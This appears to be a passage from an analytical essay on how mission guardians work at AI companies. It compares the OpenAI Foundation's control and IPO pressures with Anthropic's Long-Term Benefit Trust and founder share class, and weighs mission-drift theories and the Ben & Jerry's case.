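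The shares do affect how independent the Foundation can be. Nearly all its wealth depends on one company, so the charity could lose a lot of money if its safety committee held back a model. A 10% fall in the share price would reduce the value of its shares by about $14 billion, more than 300 times what it gave away in 2025. OpenAI says the shareholding is an advantage because it aligns incentives "around impact and growth". Growth and impact may often go together, but the committee is there to deal with cases where they conflict.

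The Foundation could remove much of this conflict by selling its entire 26% stake. It would still appoint the whole board, because that power comes from its separate Class N stock. Its grant money would then no longer depend on OpenAI's success, and it would have no financial reason to approve a risky release.

### Going public

Business Today reported on 9 June 2026 that OpenAI had confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Days later, 42 state attorneys general began investigating the company, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026).

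OpenAI argues that its structure lets the company raise capital and hire talented people while keeping the charity in charge. When it announced the structure, it claimed "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". This is defensible as a description of the legal documents, because no other major developer has a charity that appoints every director, or a charter that rules out considering profit in safety decisions.

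EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 non-profit, labour and philanthropic organisations, wants the SEC to pause OpenAI's IPO or attach conditions until the company discloses more about its governance. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, coalition members Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026) write that no charity of this kind has ever taken a company it controls public. They warn that shareholders could lose money at any time because the Foundation must put its mission above the share price and has the final word on "safety and security" decisions, which nobody has defined. They also report that California's attorney general has confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI.

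This is in tension with the complaint in *OpenAI Report Card* that the Foundation was never likely to put its mission ahead of profit. If that is true, shareholders have little to fear from the mission. Both criticisms could still be partly right, because future directors may use legal power that their predecessors left unused for years. Gioino reports that Fried shares this long-term worry, although he expects the present directors to do nothing "crazy". She also writes that Altman selected the current board himself, which is slightly too strong, since D'Angelo was already on the board before Altman's dismissal.

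Not For Private Gain, the group of critics behind the open letter, wrote in November 2025 that how OpenAI carried out the agreement might matter more than its legal terms. The group has questioned whether a few part-time directors can oversee the safety of a company this large. *OpenAI Report Card* interprets the agreement as requiring the Foundation to give the safety committee enough staff. The text is closer to giving the Foundation a right to help from the company than a duty to staff the committee. That right is strong because the Foundation's board makes the final decision on what help it reasonably needs, so its directors could fix a staff shortage.

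The IPO may put more pressure on the structure than anything since 2023. Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement should investors refuse to pay a reasonable price because of the Foundation's control. The Foundation would have to consent to any loss of its powers, and nine of the 11 directors who would vote on that also sit on the board of the company that wants to sell the shares.

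## Anthropic: a company whose directors are mostly chosen by a trust

Unlike OpenAI, which began as a charity and added a business when it needed money, Anthropic has been a for-profit company from the start. Its founders planned a body to protect its mission before the company had much business. An early version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, was in the documents that Anthropic's first large investors signed in 2021. Lawyers and scholars then spent two years looking for weaknesses in the design, and in 2023 the company announced the result as the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Later investors bought their shares knowing that a body they didn't control would eventually choose most of the directors.

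### Why Anthropic wanted a trust

In its announcement, Anthropic argued that AI may do enormous harm to people who have no dealings with the company, and that ordinary corporate law gives directors little reason to care about them. Public benefit corporation (PBC) status lets directors consider these people, but only stockholders can hold the directors to account. Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", with the power to elect directors but no share of the profits.

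Anthropic intended the trust for rare decisions with extreme consequences. For example, the trust could give the company's leaders a reason to check a new model for catastrophic risks when they might otherwise rush to be first to market. Anthropic did not expect the trust to interfere in everyday business, where the company thought commercial success and the public good usually go together.

This is a good answer to the weakness of PBC law, but it raises the same question about the trustees. They hold no equity (Anthropic, 2026), so they gain nothing from a risky release or from preventing one. Challenging the company makes a trustee's life harder, and only conscience and reputation give them a reason to do it.

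### The trustees and their powers

The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search:

- Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust
- Jason Matheny, then head of the RAND Corporation
- Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action
- Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US
- Paul Christiano, who later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board

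Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, much as a charity's directors do. By October 2026, only Shah remained of the original five, and one seat was empty. Lichtenberg lists the other three trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

The trust's main power comes from a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. This power was to grow in stages, from one of five directors in 2023 to two from July 2024 and three from November 2024. The board later expanded to seven.

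The trustees were late to use this power. They were due to elect their first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice, the software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024. Kreps left the board in May 2026, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trustees had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors elected by the trust (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and three elected by stockholders (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi). The charter in force at the time let the chief executive break a tie, so while the seat was empty Dario Amodei could win an evenly split vote, even though the trust had the right to choose a majority of the board.

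The trust also has a right to advance notice of some major events, which gives the trustees time to act through the directors they chose. These events include the transfer of most of the company's shares and, on loops's reading of the charter, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model.

The trust can stop company decisions, as Bilanz reports, but mainly indirectly. Citing the company's filing, Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, and they can choose directors who will say no. They can veto some releases directly, but only under a company policy that applies in particular circumstances.

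### The failsafe

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct it. Most changes need the trustees' consent, but a "failsafe" lets a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the failsafe protects stockholders from the trustees, and that the required majority rises over time because the need for commitment grows as the technology becomes more powerful.

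How well the trust could resist stockholders depended on the size of that majority, which Anthropic did not publish at first. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found figures in the charter, which its author obtained from the state of Delaware. Stockholders could meet the threshold in either of two ways:

| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| By separate groups | A majority of the founders' voting shares, of the earliest investors' (Series A) shares and of the other voting preferred shares | 75% of the founders' voting shares, 50% of the Series A shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares |
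| By all votes together | 75% | 85% |

Changing the relevant parts of the charter also required support from at least 75% of the board, which means six directors on a board of seven. Since the trust elects four of the seven, at least three of the directors it chose would have to vote to weaken it. This protection was much stronger than Anthropic's brief description of the failsafe had suggested.

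It did not fully reassure AI Lab Watch, because the separate trust agreement was still secret and might have contained an easier route. The suspicion was reasonable, since when loops examined the charter as amended in September 2026, loops found no clause letting stockholders override the trust and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement.

The public listing then changed who had the votes. The rules in the table counted several kinds of preferred stock, but after the listing Anthropic had five classes of common stock, one of which gave the founders a majority of the general vote. If the 85% rule had carried over unchanged and applied to that vote, the founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of everyone else's votes. Outside investors could never reach 85% without the founders. Founder control would therefore make the trust safer from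 investors but more vulnerable to the founders.

### What the 2026 filing revealed

Anthropic filed publicly for its stock-market listing on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies must file before selling shares to the public, describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of stock.

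| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, one vote per share, up to 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | No |
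| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |

The main surprise was the single Class F share held by seven of Anthropic's co-founders, which outvotes all public shareholders combined on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. New share sales cannot dilute its voting power. Yet Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, and Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven together own roughly a tenth. Dina (2026) points out in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the group leaves out an eighth co-founder, Ben Mann.

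The founders can use this power only if most of them agree on how to vote. If they don't, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the public shareholders decide the outcome.

The Class F share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. The board then becomes staggered, so only some directors come up for election each year, which usually stops a new controlling owner from replacing them all at one meeting. This would matter less at Anthropic, because stockholders would still elect only three of the seven directors. The trust's share has no expiry date.

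Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, because one holder has more than half the general vote. Controlled companies don't have to have a majority of independent directors, or independent committees to nominate directors and set executives' pay. This exemption removes a safeguard that ordinary investors have at most listed companies. The trust may partly replace that safeguard, since its trustees have no stake in the company and can choose independent directors.

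In the filing, Anthropic warns that its directors must balance investors' financial interests against the public benefit, and that safety assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. These warnings don't commit Anthropic to sacrificing profit, and companies fill such documents with warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to sound as much like a normal company as it can.

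The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a non-profit manager behaves better than an owner because the manager can enjoy only part of any surplus. A founder who will keep only 20% of any gain is in a similar position. But each founder has about 240 million shares, worth around $20 billion at the offer price of $83, so even a fifth of them is worth around $4 billion. A founder who cares about the causes that will receive the rest also has a reason to want the share price to rise.

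The founders don't lose control by giving the shares away, because the Class F vote does not depend on how many other shares they own. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

Anthropic put another 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. At the offer price, they were worth about $70 billion, half the value of the OpenAI Foundation's shares at the end of 2025. Unlike the Foundation, the fund has no power over who runs the company, because Class N shares have no ordinary votes.

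### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust's majority on the board is less secure than it looks.

Even if all of Anthropic's founders and employees wanted to dismiss one of the trust's directors, they could not do so in an ordinary election and would have to persuade the trustees. The filing gives the trust the general authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up the majority of the board. The founders' 50.1% of the vote applies only to the other directors and to general matters, and the employees' shares carry no vote on either.

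They would have to go around the trustees by changing the trust itself or the powers of its share. That would be a new version of the failsafe, in which employees' consent replaces investors' consent. It would also explain why Anthropic created Class E stock, which Popular AI describes as giving employees a vote on "specified protections". But the filing's summary of the share classes does not state that these protections include the trust, or what proportion of employees would have to agree. Mowshowitz states his conclusion in one line of a list.

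His reading is plausible, and he had read the filing closely. But it is best understood as a claim about rewriting the rules, because under the existing rules the founders and employees would lose. The difference matters in a dispute over a single model, because the board can vote in an afternoon and changing the trust would probably take longer.

### A profitable model that the trust's directors want to hold back

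Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that would earn billions of dollars in its first few months. Tests suggest a small chance that it would help someone make a dangerous virus. The four directors whom the trust elected want to wait for better safeguards. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the third stockholder-elected director think the existing safeguards are good enough, and the other five founders agree.

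Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer first decide whether a model's risk assessment and release plan are adequate (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). If nobody intervenes, Amodei can approve the release.

The one important exception is when management's case for releasing a model relies heavily on the argument that doing so adds little danger because other companies' systems already pose much the same risk. Both the board and the trust must then explicitly approve the risk report, so the trustees could block the release by refusing. However, this veto comes from the company's own policy, which is easier to change than a charter.

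In every other case, the four directors have to act through the board. They could outvote the other three and instruct management to delay a release. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, said he had not seen an explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on releases. The board does not need one, because it appoints the chief executive and can dismiss one who ignores it. But dismissal is a drastic way to delay a product, and directors might hesitate to threaten it over a small risk.

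A four-to-three majority is also easily lost. If one of the trust's seats were empty, as it was in October 2026, the vote would be three to three, and under the charter then in force the chief executive would break the tie in favour of release. If one of the four changed their mind, the founders' side would win four to three. Sharma adds that one seat needs approval beyond the trust's, so the trustees may not be free to choose all four directors.

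If all four directors refuse to change their position, the founders can't vote them out. The founders could ask the trustees to replace the directors, and the decision would then be up to four or five people with no money at stake. They could also go to court, since the holder of the Class F share has a right to enforce the trust agreement, and argue that the trustees had failed to balance the interests of stockholders and the public responsibly. But a judge would have to find that waiting for better safeguards was outside the trust's purpose, which is partly to make sure someone considers waiting.

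Outside stockholders have even less power. To sue to enforce the trust agreement, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and must keep them throughout the lawsuit. Class N shares do not ordinarily vote, which makes it harder for Amazon or Google to qualify. Directors could invoke the safe harbour for PBC directors against a lawsuit over their duty to balance interests.

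The founders' best remaining option would be to appeal to employees. If Mowshowitz is right, employees' votes could help change the trust. Even if he is wrong, employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Anthropic's staff might side with the trust if they thought the danger was real. But they own shares or hope to, and they would be choosing between directors most of them have never met and the founders who hired them.

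Some of the pressure would come from contracts, because a supplier with no vote could still make a long delay expensive. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that $20 billion of financing of that kind was still to come by the time of the listing, and that Google's purchase of about $10 billion in shares reduced it to $10 billion. The filing also shows $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026).

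Sharma suggests that boards should test whether their company could survive a 90-day delay. Anthropic could, so the four directors could fairly say that it can afford to wait, at least for a few months. It raised about $117 billion, after costs, from the listing and a private sale alongside it. That is about seven times its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz puts at $16.8 billion, and holding back one model would cost much less than one quarter's revenue.

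So the trust's directors would probably win at first if all four seats were full and the trustees supported them. Whether they kept winning would depend on the employees. They could also outvote Dario Amodei in the opposite case, where he wanted to hold back a model and they thought its medical benefits justified the risk.

### Is the trust too weak, or are the founders too strong?

The earliest critics worried about investors' power over the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could act against their wishes. Much of this criticism was about secrecy, and the company has since answered part of it by filing the trust agreement. It has also begun to publish an annual public benefit report, which is more than Delaware requires. Anthropic's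 *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) includes a commentary from the trust. The trustees could make these commentaries more useful by saying when they disagreed with the company and what happened next.

*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on an effective altruism forum, calls the trust and the board weak, opaque and open to investors' influence, and complains that at least one of the trust's directors has no visible focus on the risk that AI could destroy humanity. Mowshowitz similarly thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds support his view. Christiano was a specialist in AI safety, while the four trustees in October 2026 had backgrounds in global health, foreign policy, economics and physics.

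Anthropic could reply that trustees choose directors and don't evaluate models, so judgement and independence matter more than technical knowledge. Bernanke has more experience of making unpopular decisions in a crisis than most AI researchers do. But the trustees have to recognise when a director is wrong about a model's dangers, and without expertise of their own they depend on what the company's staff tell them. They could reduce that dependence by hiring an AI safety specialist whom Anthropic could not fire.

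Since the filing, the more serious objection has been that the founders hold the power. Anthropic justifies this in the filing by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). Founder control protects the mission from investors who would vote for faster growth, and the founders may well understand the mission better than anyone.

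This argument fits poorly with the case for the trust. In 2023 Anthropic argued that good intentions were not enough, and that directors needed to answer to someone without a financial interest. With the Class F share, the public must rely on the character of seven people who have billions of dollars at stake, even after their pledges. Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts" on character too, and notes that the founders helped select the first ones. The trustees, however, own no shares in the company.

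The founders also have less control than might be expected from the 50.1% figure. They elect a minority of the board, and as long as the trust survives they cannot get a majority without its cooperation. They have the most control in ordinary times, when Dario Amodei runs the company, Daniela Amodei chairs the board and the trust's directors see no reason to object.

That position will end when enough of the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, though more precisely it would choose most of the directors, who oversee the people running the company. Public investors would elect the other three directors. The trustees by then will have been chosen by earlier trustees, not by stockholders, and may be several generations removed from the five whom Anthropic's board selected in 2023.

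## Whether mission guardians can withstand investors

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust are mission guardians, bodies that can put a company's mission ahead of its investors' wishes. Many legal scholars doubt they will do so for long and expect mission drift, in which growth or profit gradually replaces the stated purpose, regardless of the charter.

The best-known account of how this happens comes from Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who call it amoral drift. Suppose a listed company could make more money by polluting a river, but most of its shareholders would rather it didn't. A bidder who plans to pollute offers $110 for shares that trade at $100. Someone with 100 shares gains $1,000 by accepting, and refusing would almost certainly not stop the takeover. Most shareholders therefore accept, and the bidder pollutes the river. Directors who expect such a bid may pollute first,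 so that a bidder has nothing extra to offer.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against pressure from ordinary shareholders but overlooked a bigger danger. They gave shares to researchers and computing suppliers they cannot do without, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". Superstakeholders who dislike a decision can halt the work, whereas ordinary shareholders can only complain or sell their shares.

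### Money that arrives in stages

The legal scholar Gad Weiss explains in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026) that venture capitalists usually invest in rounds, so a young company that is running out of cash has to keep them happy. If they refuse to invest again, other investors will suspect that something is wrong. An investor can therefore make the next round conditional on the company releasing a product early.

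Weiss gives an example in which even a perfectly public-spirited guardian gives in to an investor. A safety feature would make a product worth 10 units more to society but slightly less profitable. The investor threatens to cut off all funding unless the company releases the product immediately, without the feature. If the company closes, society gets neither the product's benefits nor its harms.

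| Value to society without the feature | Value with the feature | What the guardian does under pressure | What society loses because of the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Lets the company close | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Lets the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Releases the product without the feature | 10 |

In the last row, the guardian gives in because 5 is better than nothing. So a guardian that backs down isn't necessarily corrupt or insincere.

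The example assumes that the investor would carry out the threat. But an investor who closes the company loses its investment, and the safer product might still make money. If the investor expected the guardian to refuse, it might do better to pay for the feature. A guardian known to be stubborn could then get 15 where a reasonable one gets 5. Weiss would reply that a guardian who really cared only about minimising risk would also block products that society would be better off having.

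If staged funding is the main cause of drift, mission guardians should be weakest when a company is short of cash and grow stronger as it becomes richer. OpenAI's attempt to end its charity's control fits this, since investors had just made their funding conditional on a restructuring. Anthropic is now in a much stronger financial position. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion even before its listing and still had $131 billion of it. Investors could not force it to release a model this winter by withholding money.

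That could change, because Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, more than three times the cash it had after the listing. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions, but Mowshowitz calls it profitable and reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026. They may both be right, since most of the computing bills have yet to arrive. If sales don't grow fast enough to pay them, Anthropic will need investors again.

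### Suppliers that also own shares

Sam Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest outside investor, and many people believe it supplied much of the investment as computing credits.

Corporate investors often want something other than a return on their shares. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture-capital arms in which only 11% gave financial goals priority over strategic ones, such as early access to a start-up's technology or more customers for the parent company's products. Deals that included corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI start-ups over most of 2023.

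A profit cap like OpenAI's old one does little to restrain a shareholder that can also profit by selling computing to the company. Weiss thinks a cap might even make matters worse, because investors who cannot share fully in a company's long-term success have less reason to accept a cost today for safety that pays off years later.

If dependence on suppliers is the main problem, having plenty of money will not solve it. We should expect suppliers to press for larger computing orders and early access to models more than for dividends. Anthropic's relationship with the chipmaker Broadcom shows how these interests can overlap. Broadcom supplies the company with computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for it, and on 20 November 2026 it also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares, as Zinner reports.

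Anthropic is less exposed than OpenAI was in 2023, because it has several large suppliers and no single one could easily halt its work. But they all gain when Anthropic buys more computing power, so competition between them may get the company a better price but doesn't help a guardian who wants to slow the company down.

### Staff and founders who can leave

Start-ups pay people partly in shares because they can't afford to pay them entirely in cash. *Amoral Drift* argues that this changes what employees want. Employees on a fixed salary prefer a stable employer, because they gain little if a risk succeeds and lose their jobs if it fails, but those with shares may prefer the risk. AI researchers also have less to fear from failure, because other companies are eager to hire them.

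Employees can have a lot of money at stake. In February 2024 OpenAI's employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, compared with $29 billion a year earlier. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, outside investors began pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares, and some considered valuing their own stakes at zero. If owning shares leads to mission drift, staff should oppose guardians most strongly when a chance to sell is close, and OpenAI's staff did oppose the board at such a time. But loyalty to Altman would also have led them to oppose the board, just as it would have led them to sign the letter.

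One remedy would be to give staff more shares if the company meets its safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. *Amoral Drift* notes that somebody would have to measure safety, and that person would have great influence over everyone's pay. Such awards also usually pay out after about three years, while some of the dangers may take decades to appear. Alternatively, the company could pay staff in cash raised by selling bonds that it must repay only if it fails to meet its public goals. Finding enough buyers would be difficult, though some investors of this kind exist. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, bought a stake in Anthropic in 2024 with the aim of maintaining its ethical commitments, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025).

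A founder can have as much power as the whole staff. Venture capitalists often choose companies for their founders, and Weiss points out that a founder's departure may leave investors owning an empty shell. If founders' power decides disputes, guardians will usually win only when the founders agree with them. The outcome need not favour profit, because a cautious founder could make investors accept a delay that no guardian could impose. But the mission may not outlast the founders' commitment to it.

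In all these relationships, a charter binds the company but not its staff, who are its most valuable assets and can take what they know to a company with a different charter. The Harvard legal scholar Roberto Tallarita raises this problem in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). According to Matteo Gatti's review in Jotwell, Tallarita thinks Microsoft's offer to hire Altman and his colleagues was like buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Big technology companies have since done something similar. Weiss reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft hired staff from Adept AI, Character.AI and Inflection respectively and licensed their technology, without buying the companies.

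Tallarita also argues that a charter that completely ruled out putting profit first would drive investors to developers with vaguer promises. He wants AI companies to appoint directors with more varied views, but thinks only governments can deal with the gravest dangers, using controls like those on nuclear weapons.

These arguments show that refusing investors can do an organisation serious harm, but not that investors' interests prevail whatever the charter says. In 2025 OpenAI's investors had money, computing power and a popular founder on their side, and the charity still kept control because two attorneys general insisted on it. The claim that investors' interests always prevail is also hard to test, because a sceptic can count it as confirmed when a guardian gives in and, when one holds out, say that the real test has not come yet.

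### Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter, whose main example is an ice-cream company, worry about the opposite problem, that guardians may do too much. Investors cannot dismiss such guardians, and no bonus scheme can reward them for serving an aim as open-ended as benefiting humanity, so only their own judgement holds them to the mission.

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made progressive politics part of the brand. By 1999 the company's share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer-goods company Unilever bought it. Under the deal, Unilever accepted an 11-member board with nine independent directors who would choose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations, while the board looked after the social mission and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably thought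 would damage the brand's integrity.

For two decades the board and Unilever kept their quarrels private. The board says that in 2008 it persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont.

The public dispute was about Israel. Since the late 1980s a local businessman, Avi Zinger, had held a licence to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and in Israeli-controlled territory beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers because of their location, so Zinger could hardly stop selling in the settlements without also stopping in Israel.

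On 19 July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel under a different arrangement, but the board publicly disowned that promise.

Unilever's market value soon fell by almost $10 billion, though it had also published disappointing results at about the same time. Gioino puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, but other factors are more likely to have contributed over that longer period. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever investments, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of the stock.

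Fried and Reiter also mention that Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced in September 2022 that he would retire. That is weak evidence of damage from the boycott, because the headline of the Reuters report they cite refers to the "GSK debacle", a failed takeover bid, and to the arrival of an activist investor.

Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him everything he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories for as long as he liked, including the brand's Hebrew name and the right to register Arabic ones. The board sued Unilever the following month. In a settlement that December, Unilever agreed to provide $5 million for human-rights and humanitarian groups and to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of breaking the agreement.

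In June 2025 Unilever stopped giving the Ben & Jerry's Foundation about $5 million a year, saying that the foundation's trustees had resisted an audit. By the end of the year Unilever had spun off its ice-cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new owner introduced a nine-year term limit that removed Mittal and two other directors, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. In January 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge these changes.

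Fried and Reiter use "double trouble" to describe guardians who hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. They interpret OpenAI's 2023 crisis as an example, because the directors endangered the investors and may have left OpenAI less safe.

### What three firms can show

Fried and Reiter found only three companies that combined outside investors with guardians whose mission could seriously conflict with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of them had a public crisis. Even if the three were a random sample, two crises would be consistent with a true crisis rate from about 9% to 99%. Weiss declines to judge these structures by what happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, because two firms are too few to separate the effects of a structure from those of everything else about a company.

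The record looks better if we count years, because the three companies have had guardians for a combined 35 years or so and have had two public crises in that time. Successes are also easy to miss, because the press is unlikely to hear about a guardian who quietly talks managers out of a bad idea. If the board's account is right, the Waterbury factory was one such success. This only partly answers Fried and Reiter, because a single crisis at an AI company could do more harm than decades of quiet influence had prevented.

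Another difficulty is that the paper judges the guardians by their own aims, so that it doesn't have to decide whether the boycott was right. But it also argues that the boycott had nothing to do with the company's historical mission, which was about matters such as sustainable farming and opposition to genetically modified ingredients, and that the company's articles required that mission to be nonpartisan. If this is right, the directors abandoned the mission they were supposed to protect, which is a serious failing but a different one from making things worse by pursuing it.

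The directors partly succeeded by their own standards. The ice cream stayed on sale, but Ben & Jerry's no longer had a licensee in Israel, Zinger did not get the English trademarks, and Palestinian farmers gained a customer. Fried and Reiter acknowledge in a footnote that "taking a stand" may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding.

We also don't know what would have happened otherwise. If OpenAI's directors had kept Altman in November 2023, the board might still have lost its influence, only more slowly. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened under directors who answered to investors. They are probably right, but such directors might have avoided a crisis by never challenging Altman or Unilever.

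Perhaps the most important objection is that the guardians lost in both cases because they were too weak. Unilever controlled the company's operations, and OpenAI's staff could leave together for Microsoft, so one could conclude that guardians need more power. The two cases support the narrower lesson that guardians who overestimate their power can do a lot of damage.

Weiss also worries that guardians may know too little to check what the founders tell them, a problem that more power wouldn't solve. A suspicious director may block a feature even when the founders correctly say it is harmless. Technical knowledge matters less where the risk is social, such as a music recommender narrowing people's tastes. But Weiss thinks a founder with a profit motive may sometimes be better than a guardian at judging whether people might lose control of a system.

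### The kill switch

To deal with reckless guardians, Fried and Reiter suggest a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of investors remove them. Anthropic's failsafe was one, and they think it made a crisis like OpenAI's much less likely there. They admit that it reduces the guardians' power to serve the mission.

It is hard to let shareholders stop a mistaken guardian without also letting them stop a sound one. Suppose two guardians each delay a model for six months, and each delay costs shareholders $20 billion. One guardian has good evidence of a 2% chance that the model would help somebody start an epidemic, while the other has misread a test. Shareholders who can't assess the evidence see the same loss in both cases, so if they would use the switch against the mistaken guardian, they would probably use it against the sound one too. Requiring a larger majority to use the switch makes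 both guardians harder to stop.

Fried and Reiter reply that shareholders are unlikely to remove guardians when humanity is at risk, and that those who wanted to might hold back for fear of public criticism or government intervention. This is convincing if the danger is obvious, but less so in the example, where the danger is only a 2% chance, most of the victims would be strangers, and the $20 billion loss is certain.

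The switch also affects guardians when nobody uses it. Fried told Gioino that guardians can push a company in a certain direction but "they can't go too far". Cautious guardians who don't know how much investors would tolerate will stay well short of the limit, and may give up delays that investors would have accepted.

Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, before Anthropic's listing gave its founders a majority of the general vote. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust, outside investors have lost much of their protection against reckless trustees. The power to overrule the trust would then belong to the people whom *Amoral Drift* considers the greatest threat to a mission.

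A better arrangement might give the switch to someone with no money at stake, such as a court. The attorneys general who oversee OpenAI's charity already do part of this job, since they can intervene if it neglects its mission. But they have no duty to protect investors from directors who take the mission too far. Fried and Reiter suspect that the attorneys general may lack the will, the means or the political influence to act even against neglect.

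Fried and Reiter expect few companies to choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. So far they seem to be right. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati each founded a company after leaving OpenAI, and Gioino notes that neither gave their company such a guardian.

### Controlling foundations without the conflict

Defenders of OpenAI's structure can point to successful companies that foundations or trusts have controlled for many years. Fried and Reiter describe several, but none has OpenAI's conflict between mission and profit.

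| Company | Who controls it | Are there outside investors? |
|---|---|---|
| Hershey | A charitable trust with about 80% of the votes | Yes |
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation that appoints most of the directors | Yes |
| Bosch | A trust with 93% of the votes | No; a charity owns about 94% of the shares |
| Mozilla | A foundation that owns the whole company | No |
| Patagonia | A trust that holds all the voting shares | No; a non-profit owns the other shares |

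The trust that controls Hershey, the American chocolate maker, and the foundation behind the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk both need their companies to make money, and neither exists to stop its company from selling something profitable. The Hershey trust supports a school, and its trustees would breach their duty if they appointed directors who sacrificed profit to some other cause. The Novo Nordisk foundation has several aims, including medical research and humanitarian work, and needs dividends to pay for them. There can still be friction with other shareholders. Fried and Reiter cite research that found the trust's control of Hershey had some costs for them.

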